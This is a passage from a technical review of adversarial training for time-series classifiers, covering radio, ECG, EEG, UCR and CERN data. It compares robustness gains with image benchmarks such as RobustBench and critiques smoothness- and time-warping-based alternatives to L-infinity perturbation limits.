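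Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, then used the formula to correct the training labels. They trained a ResNet on 234,000 simulated signals in 20 classes and used seven-step PGD at 20 dB for both training and testing. In one version, they removed altered signals that the maximum-likelihood method no longer assigned to the original class. In another, they replaced the labels with the probabilities the method calculated for the altered signals.

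| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9% | 19.5% |
| PGD, original labels | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| PGD, mislabelled signals removed | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| PGD, maximum-likelihood probabilities | 67.0% | 59.4% |

Better labels recovered about a third of the clean accuracy lost to PGD training and also improved accuracy under attack. Part of the usual trade-off on these signals therefore comes from training on labels that the alterations have made doubtful. The benefit was smaller on channels that distort the signal as well as add noise, where clean accuracy rose from 50.7% to 54.1% and accuracy under attack stayed at about 47%. The test attack was no stronger than the training attack, so the accuracies under attack may be too high.

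### Brain waves, wearables and pretrained encoders

The evidence on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity in the brain, is weaker. In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, Galib and Bashyal trained seven kinds of network to tell whether a person's eyes were open. All the data came from one continuous 117-second recording. The table shows accuracy on unaltered data and on PGD examples before and after adversarial training.

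| Network | Clean, before | PGD examples, before | PGD examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82% | 62% | 65% |
| Stacked LSTM | 82% | 67% | 70% |
| GRU | 81% | 61% | 65% |
| Simple recurrent network | 75% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN | 77% | 65% | 67% |
| CNN-LSTM | 76% | 59% | 68% |
| ConvLSTM | 79% | 56% | 68% |

Six networks improved by 2 to 12 points, and the simple recurrent network got worse. But Galib and Bashyal describe testing the retrained networks on the altered data they had made to fool the earlier versions. The last column therefore seems to measure resistance to old adversarial examples rather than robust accuracy under a new attack.

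Retraining raised the LSTM's accuracy on FGSM examples from 59% to 81%, almost matching its clean accuracy before retraining. The network may have learned to recognise those particular alterations. The study does not report clean accuracy after retraining.

*WearGuard*, a defence for activity recognition from wearable motion sensors, tries to repair an altered signal before classifying it. It does this with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, and adds a second module to protect the classifier itself.

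Pretrained encoders, which learn general features from unlabelled series for a classifier to use, may be robust without adversarial training. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, attacked three such encoders on all 128 UCR datasets with a budget of 0.1. The most robust, TS2Vec, lost at most 8% of its accuracy under any of five attacks.

Kroll attributes this to TS2Vec learning by comparing features at several time scales. In the comparison of PGD and SWAP described earlier, however, PGD succeeded against the same encoder about half the time. This large disagreement suggests that the attack settings matter at least as much as the encoder. Testing whether pretraining can replace adversarial training would require stronger attacks and a PGD-trained version for comparison.

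### Network type and size

The heart-trace and radio studies each trained two networks on the same data with the same budgets, and in both studies the larger network was more robust after PGD training. On heartbeats, the 30-layer CNN beat the eight-layer MLP by 7.6 points under PGD and by much more under SAP. On radio signals, the ResNet beat the smaller network by 7.4 points when both were trained and attacked at 20 dB.

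The loss of clean accuracy from PGD training follows a less clear pattern. It was only 1.4 points larger for the heartbeat CNN than for the MLP, but 16.7 points larger for the radio ResNet than for the small network. The networks in each pair differ in design as well as size, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

Results for normally trained networks are a poor guide to which will do best after adversarial training. PGD reduced both heartbeat networks to 0% accuracy, but they differed clearly after adversarial training. The ranking of normally trained networks can also change with the task. The radio ResNet was more robust than the small network on 24 classes. On an easier task with four modulations, in Maroto and colleagues' earlier paper, the ResNet kept 27.9% accuracy at 20 dB and the small network kept 48.5%. A classical method based on hand-designed signal statistics fell from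 97.7% to 25.0%, the level of random guessing.

The other comparisons are less controlled. Han's ResNet18 gained more than InceptionTime, but on a different selection of datasets. In the EEG study, the attack settings varied between networks. *ReLATE+* treats the choice of network as a defence. For a new dataset, it finds the most similar one already tested and tries the three networks, out of 14 types, that did best there. This reduced computation by 78% on average and came within about 2% of the best possible choice. The method did not adversarially train any of the 14 networks, and doing so may change their rankings.

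## How the gains compare with those on images

PGD training has raised the accuracy of time-series classifiers under attack by from a few percentage points on CERN data to 65 points on heartbeat data. Image researchers have worked on the method for longer, with larger networks and a shared benchmark, so their results provide a standard for judging these gains.

### The image record

Mądry and colleagues set early benchmarks for images in 2017. Their adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for an ordinarily trained one. Under PGD with a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 89.3% correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 45.8%.

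Most later results appear on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that tests every entry with AutoAttack. It accepts only deterministic networks with generally nonzero gradients, so Han's randomised ensemble for time series would not qualify. The table shows how the image results have developed. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width relative to the basic design.

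| Data and network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (2017) | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | More photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | Generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | Generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
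| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2020) | None | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-L12 (2022) | None | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet, ViT-g/14 (2024) | About a billion web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 network in the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks a modified version of the network, MeanSparse, first with 75.3%, but RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 73.1%. RobustBench is meant to record the lowest accuracy reached by any known attack, so the higher figure probably comes from AutoAttack alone and the lower one from an attack adapted to the defence.

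On ImageNet at 4/255, the top downloadable model listed by RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 59.7%. Two larger projects achieved much higher accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the billion-parameter network in the last row of the table (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). Wu, Huang and colleagues then reached 71.5% with generated images and larger models (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, 2025).

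### Images and signals side by side

The next table puts images and signals on one scale. Each row gives accuracy before and after adversarial training, and the budget is in standard deviations of the data. The share kept is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, both after training. The share recovered is the part of the accuracy lost to the attack that training restores:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{robust after} - \text{robust before}}{\text{clean before} - \text{robust before}}$$

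| Data and network | Classes | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share kept | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 10 | 0.97 | 99.2% → 98.8% | – → 89.3% | 90% | At most 90% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 10 | 0.13 | 95.2% → 87.3% | – → 45.8% | 52% | At most 48% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 10 | 0.13 | 94.8% → 92.4% | 0.0% → 67.3% | 73% | 71% |
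| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 76.5% → 64.0% | 0.0% → 35.0% | 55% | 46% |
| UCR archive, InceptionTime | Varies | 0.1 if normalised | 82.3% → 80.7% | 43.7% → 53.8% | 67% | 26% |
| UCR subset, ResNet18 | Varies | 0.1 if normalised | 80.7% → 80.0% | 49.5% → 64.3% | 80% | 47% |
| Heartbeats, CNN | 5 | About 0.5 | 93.8% → 91.2% | 0.0% → 64.7% | 71% | 69% |
| 12-lead heart traces, CNN | 9 | About 0.05 | 79.6% → 82.7% | 0.4% → 63.6% | 77% | 80% |
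| Radio, small network | 24 | 0.10 | 45.2% → 37.2% | 5.1% → 25.1% | 67% | 50% |
| Radio, ResNet | 24 | 0.10 | 60.8% → 36.1% | 17.7% → 32.5% | 90% | 34% |
| CERN beam losses, CNN | 3 | 0.12 | 93.9% → 94.3% | 79.4% → 86.2% | 91% | 47% |
| CERN beam losses, CNN | 3 | 0.24 | 93.9% → 94.3% | 39.2% → 57.8% | 61% | 34% |
| Pen recordings | 20 | 0.3 | 98.2% → 95.4% | Near 0% → not stated | – | – |

The budgets for the heart traces are guesses that assume a standard deviation of a fifth of the signal's peak.

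Figures within a row are the safest to compare because they share a dataset and a budget. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because RobustBench's networks were tested with AutoAttack, while the signal networks were tested with PGD, which can miss adversarial examples. For example, Rice and colleagues reported 58% robust accuracy under PGD for a CIFAR-10 network that scored 53.4% under AutoAttack. A similar correction would lower the signal figures by a few points, or by more where the PGD settings were poor.

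Two further differences favour the CERN rows over the image rows. The attacker could not alter the two channels independently, and a window counted as robust if its label stayed the same, even if that label was wrong. Every label stays the same without an attack, so 100% is a fairer baseline than clean accuracy. With that baseline, the share kept would be 86% and 58%, and the share recovered 33% and 31%. The UCR rows average over many datasets, some of them probably not normalised, and the attack used in training may have been too weak. These rows are therefore of little use for comparing any one kind of signal with photographs.

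The radio rows and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 row are the closest match. Their budgets are 0.10 and 0.13 standard deviations, and both tests used 20 PGD steps. However, the radio task has 24 classes, and many of its signals are so noisy that even the better network starts at only 60.8% accuracy.

The share of clean accuracy kept under attack can mislead, because it can rise when clean accuracy falls. A network that always gave the same answer would keep 100%. The radio ResNet keeps 90%, more than the best CIFAR-10 network (79%), but only because it misclassifies nearly two-thirds of clean signals.

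InceptionTime on the UCR archive and the small radio network both keep a 67% share after adversarial training, but the radio network gained far more from it. Its share rose from 11%, while InceptionTime's rose from 53%.

### Direction and size of the gain

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy in every row that gives figures for before and after. Robust accuracy therefore improves on signals as it does on images, across several kinds of sensor and network.

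In percentage points, the gains are often smaller on signals than on images. Adversarial training added 67 points for the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 35 for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only 7 to 20 on the UCR, radio and CERN data. Image networks gain more partly because their accuracy under attack is close to zero without adversarial training. Both of RobustBench's ordinary networks score 0%, and Zheng and colleagues measured 6.0% for another ImageNet network under 20 steps of PGD.

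Ordinary signal classifiers sometimes keep much of their accuracy at small budgets, which leaves less room for improvement. The clearest case is the CERN network, where the attack failed to change the prediction for 87.2% of windows at a combined budget of 0.06 standard deviations. Perfect protection could have added at most 12.8 points, and fine-tuning added 4.7.

Time-series classifiers are not inherently robust. Without adversarial training, the ECG networks fell to about 0% accuracy under attack, as the image networks did. The networks tested on the CERN data and the UCR archive had high accuracy under attack even before adversarial training, but this probably reflects the particular data, perturbation budgets and attacks.

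The share recovered allows for these different starting points. It ranges from 26% to 80% on signals, while Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and the ImageNet ResNet-50, which used no extra data, recovered at most 48% and 46%. By this measure, plain PGD training works about as well on signals as on photographs, though the range on signals is wide and the heart-trace budgets are uncertain. The newer image networks recovered more, and the WideResNet-28-10 trained on generated images recovered 71%.

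In both fields, the gains from adversarial training do not carry over reliably to other disturbances. On images, adversarial training helps on average over many kinds of corruption, but it can hurt on a particular one. When Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Ma and Liang's results with random noise on electrocardiograms were also mixed.

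### The loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel measured the accuracy loss on images by comparing the models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same design. Under an L-infinity limit, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Many designs had no published result from ordinary training, so Bunzel substituted related designs. Without those substitutes, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

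*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a more direct comparison, because the same researchers trained three sizes of network on ImageNet with and without adversarial training. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. RobustBench lists clean accuracies of 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8% for the adversarially trained versions, a loss of 8 to 9 points.

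Some of the losses on signals are smaller than these figures and others are larger. On radio signals, clean accuracy fell by 8.0 points for the small network and 24.7 for the ResNet. It fell by less than 3 points on the UCR archive, the heartbeats and the pen recordings, and rose slightly on the 12-lead and CERN data. Such rises are rare on images. Only one of the 164 L-infinity models in Bunzel's comparison had a higher clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points.

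The training recipe may explain part of this pattern. Han, working with the UCR archive, and Ma and Liang, working with heart traces, trained on both clean and altered series, which protects clean accuracy. Fink and colleagues at CERN started from an already trained network. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images, and Maroto and colleagues trained only on altered radio signals. A fair test would apply the same recipe to images and time series, but none of these studies did.

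A loss measured in percentage points can also look smaller on an easy task. Adversarial training lowered the pen network's accuracy by only 2.8 points, compared with 7.9 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but it multiplied the two networks' errors by about the same factor (2.5 for the pen recordings and 2.6 for CIFAR-10).

### Number of training examples

A classifier may need more training examples to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple two-class model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In a version of this model for time series, each example is a series of d values. The average series in one class is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the average in the other is the same pattern with the signs reversed. Each value also has random noise with standard deviation σ.

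Suppose the classifier takes its weights from the average of n training series, after flipping the sign of those in the second class. Each weight is then the correct +1 or −1 plus an error of about σ/√n. On a clean series, the correct parts add up to a score of about d, and the errors mostly cancel. An attacker can make all the errors count in the same direction. If the errors are much larger than 1, the attack lowers the score by about 0.8·ε·d·σ/√n, so the average score stays positive only if

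$$n \;>\; 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$$

One training series is enough for high clean accuracy if σ is somewhat below d^{1/4}. At that level of noise, the number of series needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other training method can achieve robustness with far fewer series in this model.

More data also helps image classifiers. In the table of image results, the three versions of WideResNet-70-16 have a robust accuracy of 57.1% without extra images, 65.9% with extra photographs and 70.7% with generated images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.3% to 93.3%. Training methods changed between 2020 and 2023 as well, so data may not account for all of the increase from 65.9% to 70.7%.

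The evidence on signals is only indirect. Maroto and colleagues trained on a million radio signals and recovered 34% to 50% of the lost accuracy, while Ma and Liang trained on 5,905 12-lead ECG recordings and recovered 80% of it. The amount of data therefore cannot explain the ranking by itself, although the tasks also differ in many other ways.

No signal study in the table trained the same network on increasing amounts of data. This would be easy to do with radio signals, by training on 10,000, 100,000 and a million of them. Training sets in the UCR archive also vary greatly in size, so results for each dataset would show whether the gain from adversarial training rises with the number of training series, but Han reports only averages.

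### Input dimension

Signals usually contain fewer values than images. A FordA series has 500, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the input to an ImageNet network usually has 150,528. In the linear case described earlier, having fewer values should make signals easier to defend. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, where the noise level also rises with the dimension, a CIFAR-10-sized input needs about 2.5 times as many training examples as a FordA-sized one at the same budget.

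The number of values alone does not determine robustness, though. Sampling a smooth signal twice as often makes each value appear roughly twice, and a linear classifier can give each copy half the original weight. The four-value classifier used earlier would then have eight weights, but their absolute values would still add up to 1.2, and the smallest budget that flips its label would still be 0.25. Extra values make an attack stronger only if they increase the sum of the absolute weights relative to the score.

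The ECG studies come closest to testing the dimension explanation on signals. A heartbeat has 187 values, and even a short 12-lead recording has 24,000. When Ma and Liang trained and attacked CNNs at a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy was 64.7% on heartbeats and 32.0% on 12-lead recordings. This fits the dimension explanation, but the 12-lead task also has more classes and far fewer training examples, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

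In other cases, length predicts the results poorly. The LSTM results on PowerCons and GunPoint, for instance, differed widely although the series are about equally long. The role of input dimension in adversarial training on time series remains conjecture until someone isolates the effect of length, for example by resampling one dataset at several rates and repeating the whole experiment at each.

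### Class separation

A robust classifier is possible if the classes are far apart relative to the perturbation budget ε. Suppose any two series with different labels differ by more than 2ε at some time step. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest series in the L-infinity norm would then withstand every permitted attack on those series, because an altered series stays within ε of its original and more than ε away from every series with another label.

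Anyone can check this condition before training. Beef, with 30 training series, has at most 435 pairs to compare. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a robust rule or that the rule will work on new series. But if the data fall far short of the condition, the budget may be too large for the task. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested that their attacks barely affected some simulated datasets because of wide separation, but they did not measure the separation.

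The best evidence on signals comes from radio, where Maroto and colleagues corrected labels that the attack had made doubtful and recovered about a third of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Poor separation between classes therefore explains part of the large loss on radio signals.

Photographs have a similar problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that people also misclassified many of the altered images that fooled its best CIFAR-10 network. The paper calls such images invalid and argues for attacks that take validity into account. Some of the network's remaining errors under attack are therefore on images with no visible correct answer.

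None of the signal studies ran a comparable test with human readers. Ma and Liang judged their ECG traces by eye, and Siddiqui and colleagues do not report checking the altered letters.

The number of classes also matters, because classes usually lie closer together when there are more of them. RobustBench lists WideResNet-70-16 networks trained by the same method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. The CIFAR-10 network keeps 76% of its accuracy under attack, and the CIFAR-100 network keeps 57%. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class, so the lower figure could be due to closer classes, less data per class, or both.

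### Model capacity

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs a larger network than standard classification. A simple boundary may separate the training examples, but a robust boundary must also stay outside the whole region that the attacker can reach from each example. That boundary can be much more complicated, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

Image results support this argument. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which RobustBench lists, reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 58.5% for an 18-layer network, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points from the smallest network to the largest, so the extra capacity mainly helped under attack. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose similarly across four sizes of ConvNeXt, from 49.5% to 57.7%.

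Researchers have partly tested this explanation on signals. In the heartbeat and radio comparisons described earlier, the larger network was more robust after PGD training, but the networks in each pair also differed in design. The radio ResNet's robustness came with a much larger loss of clean accuracy, whereas larger image networks are usually more robust without such a loss.

The signal networks are also all at the small end of the size range. The CERN classifier has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 160 filters. Widening it in steps while keeping the same design and data would be an easy way to test whether capacity limits its robustness.

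### Synthetic data and scale

Data and capacity work best together, and the recent image records used large amounts of both. According to Wang and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 records relied on 50 million extra images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* derived formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Using these formulas to choose the network and dataset sizes improved on the previous record by about 3 points. The formulas also predict a ceiling that more computation alone won't overcome.

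Wu and colleagues found that the loss began to oscillate during large-scale training on generated ImageNet data, which led to overfitting, and they had to develop ways to control it. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigated whether generated training images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate the scores.

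None of the signal studies in the table included anything on this scale, so it is conjecture that generated data would produce similar gains. Radio is the most promising place to start, because a simulator can produce any number of correctly labelled signals. Maroto and colleagues used simulated signals in their work on maximum-likelihood labels, but did not vary the number of signals. Generating heart traces would require a model trained on real recordings, and a faulty model could teach the classifier patterns that don't occur in patients.

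Training a generator is harder on the smallest UCR datasets. The CIFAR-10 generators were trained on 50,000 photographs, while a generator for Beef would have 30 spectra and might do little more than copy them. Pretraining on other data could help, but that data would have to show how spectra of different meats vary, because the training set has too few examples to show it.

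## Replacing the L-infinity limit with smoothness or time-warping distances

Nearly all the results compared so far come from attacks limited by the L-infinity norm. Some researchers think this norm suits photographs but not signals, and have trained classifiers against changes limited in other ways. If they are right, high robust accuracy under an L-infinity attack is weak evidence that a classifier will stay accurate under the changes that matter in practice.

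### Objections to the L-infinity limit

PGD tends to leave visible marks on a signal. The perturbation can jump between −ε and ε wherever the gradient changes sign from one time step to the next, which produces a sawtooth on a smooth curve. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, found sawtooth patterns in UCR series altered by BIM and considered them easy to spot in a plot.

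A small delay can also produce a large L-infinity distance. If the pulse in the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) arrives one step later, two values change by the full height of the pulse, and the distance is 1. Smooth signals change less. A z-normalised sine wave with 100 time steps per cycle changes by up to 0.09 when delayed by one step and by up to 0.18 when delayed by two, so a budget of 0.1 covers only the one-step delay. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small shift raises the norm distance between two series from 0.2 to 1.4.

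A more serious objection is that an alteration may change the true class, in which case adversarial training teaches the network a wrong label. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, argue that norm limits allow such alterations to signals and that training on them can lower accuracy on real data.

### Reasons to keep the limit

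The L-infinity limit is easy to enforce, because an attack can clip each value separately. Comparing two series of length T under time warping takes about T² operations, or 250,000 for a FordA recording, while clipping takes about 500. Belkhouja and Doppa note that their limits on statistical features have no straightforward projection either. Researchers therefore often replace such limits with penalties in the attack's loss. The attack then has no fixed limit on how much it can change a series, which makes studies hard to compare.

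The L-infinity norm also models some real faults reasonably well. If a manufacturer guarantees that a sensor is accurate to within 0.1 units, each reading may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, which is exactly an L-infinity limit. Time warping describes other disturbances, such as a clock that runs fast or a person who walks more slowly than usual.

The sawtooth matters only if a person or a program inspects the signal. Pialla and colleagues trained a small network to tell altered UCR series from originals. It was right 62.0% of the time for BIM and 54.5% of the time for their own smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger network might do better, but this one could not reliably detect the sawtooth.

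A smoothness condition only rules out some of the alterations that the L-infinity limit allows, so a classifier that withstands every change of up to 0.1 also withstands every smooth change of up to 0.1. Time warping, however, allows alterations outside the limit, such as the delayed pulse, and robustness within the limit does not guarantee robustness to these.

### Penalising jagged alterations

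Pialla and colleagues call their attack the smooth gradient method (SGM). It starts from a random alteration r and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+r)\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\|r\|_2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}|r_i-r_{i+1}|$$

The first term rewards the attack for moving the class probabilities away from those for the original series. The second keeps the overall change small, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring values. All three weights were 1 in the main tests.

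Suppose a series has 100 values. An alteration that adds 0.1 to every value has an L2 norm of 1, and so does one that alternately adds and subtracts 0.1. The third term, which sums the absolute differences between neighboring values of the alteration, is zero for the first and 19.8 for the second. A sudden jump adds as much to this term as a gradual rise of the same height, so the penalty discourages repeated reversals but does not favor gradual rises over jumps.

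The researchers attacked InceptionTime on all 128 UCR datasets and compared SGM with 1,000 steps of BIM at a budget of 0.1. SGM changed about as many predictions as BIM overall, although each attack did better on some datasets. SGM's alterations had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets and were the smoothest of any attack tested, while BIM's were the roughest. Without its third term, which encourages smoothness, SGM succeeded more often on almost every dataset.

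The comparison did not use equal budgets, because SGM does not limit changes to individual values. The L2 norm is also a poor measure of how visible an alteration is. In a plotted example from the Beef dataset, SGM's alteration had the largest L2 norm of all the attacks but was the only one the researchers could not see.

### Training on precomputed smooth examples

Pialla and colleagues then generated one SGM example for each training series, added these examples to the training set and retrained the networks. SGM's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets and stayed the same on the other six. On 72 datasets, it fell to zero.

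Smooth adversarial examples may exist even when SGM's success rate is zero. SGM balances the change in the prediction against the size and roughness of the alteration. If retraining makes the prediction harder to change, the attack may settle on an alteration too small to have any effect. On Beef and Car, lowering the weight α made SGM more successful against the original networks, so weaker penalties might also help it fool some of the retrained ones.

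The researchers did not report the retrained networks' clean accuracy, and they tested the networks only against SGM, so the networks' resistance to other attacks is unknown. Rathore and colleagues' networks, which were trained on stored FGSM examples, sometimes failed badly under BIM, so training against one attack may not protect against another.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching parts of them in time. An alignment π is a list of pairs (i, j) that matches time step i of one series with time step j of the other. It starts with the first step of both series and ends with the last. From one pair to the next, i, j or both increase by one, so one time step can match several in the other series, but the order never reverses. For series with one channel, the cost of an alignment and the DTW distance are

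$$d_\pi(x,x') = \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}|x_i-x'_j|, \qquad \mathrm{DTW}(x,x') = \min_\pi\, d_\pi(x,x')$$

The best alignment matches the delayed pulse with the original pulse and zeros with zeros, so the DTW distance is 0. A taller pulse would still differ from the original under DTW by the extra height.

The minimum makes DTW awkward for gradient-based training, because the best alignment can switch suddenly as the series changes. The global alignment kernel avoids this by adding up contributions from all alignments:

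$$k(x,x') = \sum_\pi \exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_\pi(x,x')}{\nu}\Big), \qquad D(x,x') = -\nu\log k(x,x')$$

Low-cost alignments contribute most, and the constant ν controls how strongly they dominate. For example, the series (0, 1) and (1, 1) have three alignments, with costs of 1, 1 and 2, so their DTW distance is 1. The kernel distance D is 0.14 with ν = 1 and 0.93 with ν = 0.1, and it approaches the DTW distance as ν shrinks.

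### The RO-TS training method

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, used this distance in a training method called RO-TS. It solves a min-max problem in which a penalty on the kernel distance replaces the L-infinity limit:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i}\Big[L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i) - \lambda\,D(x_i,\,x_i+\delta_i)\Big]$$

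Under a time-warping distance, the attacker can make large changes to individual values with little increase in distance if the altered series still aligns well with the original. RO-TS keeps one alteration for each training series throughout training. At each iteration, it updates the network on a batch of altered series and then takes one gradient step on the alterations in that batch.

Using every alignment would be slow, so the algorithm samples some of them and keeps a running average of the kernel for each series. The paper gives the sample as 15% of all alignments, but this cannot be literal, because even the 30-step series in RacketSports, the shortest in the study, have about 10²¹ alignments.

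Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but they assume that the gradient is small only where the loss is close to its best value, which is not guaranteed for deep networks.

### RO-TS compared with PGD training

The researchers compared RO-TS with FGSM and PGD training on nine datasets, including heart traces, finger movements and racket sports. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured accuracy under FGSM attacks, PGD attacks and Gaussian noise. RO-TS was more accurate in most cases, and its accuracy on MoteStrain stayed steady as the noise grew. The results appear only as curves, so it is unclear how much more accurate it was.

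It is surprising that PGD training was outperformed under PGD attacks, because it directly reduces the network's loss under them. The settings may explain the result. In the appendix, Belkhouja and colleagues say only that the perturbation factor for the baselines was below 1, without giving the norm, the number of steps or the step size. If the limit was L-infinity and the data were z-normalised, a factor just below 1 would allow alterations with almost as much power as the signal, while a factor of 0.01 would allow almost none. A PGD-trained network could do badly because the limit used in training was too small, too large or different from the one used in testing.

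Gradient masking is another possibility, as it is with Ma and Liang's noise-to-signal penalty. The RO-TS tests cannot rule it out because they include no black-box attack that searches for adversarial examples.

To isolate the effect of the distance, the researchers also ran RO-TS with Euclidean distance. The kernel version was clearly better on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about equal on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWR. This is better evidence for time warping than the comparison with PGD training, since the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. But they used the same penalty weight λ throughout, and the two distances have different scales. The Euclidean version might have done better with a different weight.

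### How the result fits with the pen recordings

Siddiqui and colleagues found that PGD training greatly improved robustness over ordinary training on the character-trajectory benchmark. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the RO-TS study, in which Belkhouja and colleagues compared PGD training with RO-TS. PGD training could be much better than ordinary training and still worse than RO-TS.

The quality of the PGD training may also have differed. Siddiqui and colleagues used a stated budget of 0.3 and had 1,383 training series, many more than the smaller UCR datasets have. Belkhouja and colleagues describe their baseline as adding adversarial examples to the training data, which may mean they computed the examples only once, a weaker form of training.

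The choice of network could matter too. The RO-TS experiments used a network with two convolutional layers, one pooling layer and two further layers, which did not average over the whole series. Networks such as FCN and InceptionTime do, so delaying the whole signal affects them less, and training against time warping may help them less. Running RO-TS on the pen recordings, with the benchmark's attacks and budgets, would directly test the disagreement.

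### Statistical features and the true class

In their TSA-STAT attack, Belkhouja and Doppa replaced the norm limit with limits on summary statistics. The altered series must have nearly the same mean, standard deviation and root mean square as the original, and nearly the same skewness or kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution of values. The attack changes the series with a polynomial whose coefficients can differ at each time step.

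They support their claim about wrong labels with distances between classes. In ChlorineConcentration, some series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 0.3, so no single value differs by more than 0.3, and an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 could turn one series into the other exactly. This is a good reason to use a smaller budget on that dataset, but not to abandon the L-infinity norm. In their other example, from the motion dataset HAPT, the C&W attack makes changes of 1.5 or more. That is far above the 0.4 limit they set for FGSM and PGD, so the example is not evidence about those attacks.

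They also report that training with FGSM, C&W or PGD examples lowered clean accuracy, while training with TSA-STAT examples did not. With TSA-STAT, the accuracy of one network on SyntheticControl rose from 90% to 97%. The drops in accuracy are consistent with wrong labels but do not prove that the labels were wrong, because adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy on photographs that people can still recognise.

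Limits on statistics are worse at preserving labels. A heartbeat played backwards or with its values shuffled has exactly the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis as the original. These statistics ignore the order of the values, so limiting them cannot by itself keep a signal in its class.

A limit on dynamic time warping (DTW) distance can also allow alterations that change the true class. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that a DTW limit allows every alteration that a Euclidean limit of the same size allows, and more. They present this as an advantage, but it means that the DTW limit allows any class-changing alteration that the Euclidean limit does.

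Their classification results also suggest that DTW is an imperfect measure of class similarity. On Epilepsy, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest series under DTW was right 56% of the time, compared with 95% for a convolutional network. In plots of SyntheticControl, however, the classes are better separated under DTW than under Euclidean distance, so the best measure probably depends on the dataset.

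Pialla and colleagues checked more directly whether altered series keep their labels. On a set of air-written digits, SGM changed 82.9% of the predictions, but the digits they plotted looked the same as before. They also ran a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW on just over 20 UCR datasets, and in most of these it assigned the majority of altered series to their original class.

In three datasets, however, every altered series fell into a single class. The curators added all three to the archive in 2018, when they stopped normalising new data. An attack that failed on unusually scaled values could produce this pattern without any meaningful change of class.

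### Protection against other kinds of alteration

PGD training gives uneven protection against smooth attacks. On ECG recordings, for example, Ma and Liang's PGD-trained CNN withstood the smooth attack SAP far better than their PGD-trained MLP did.

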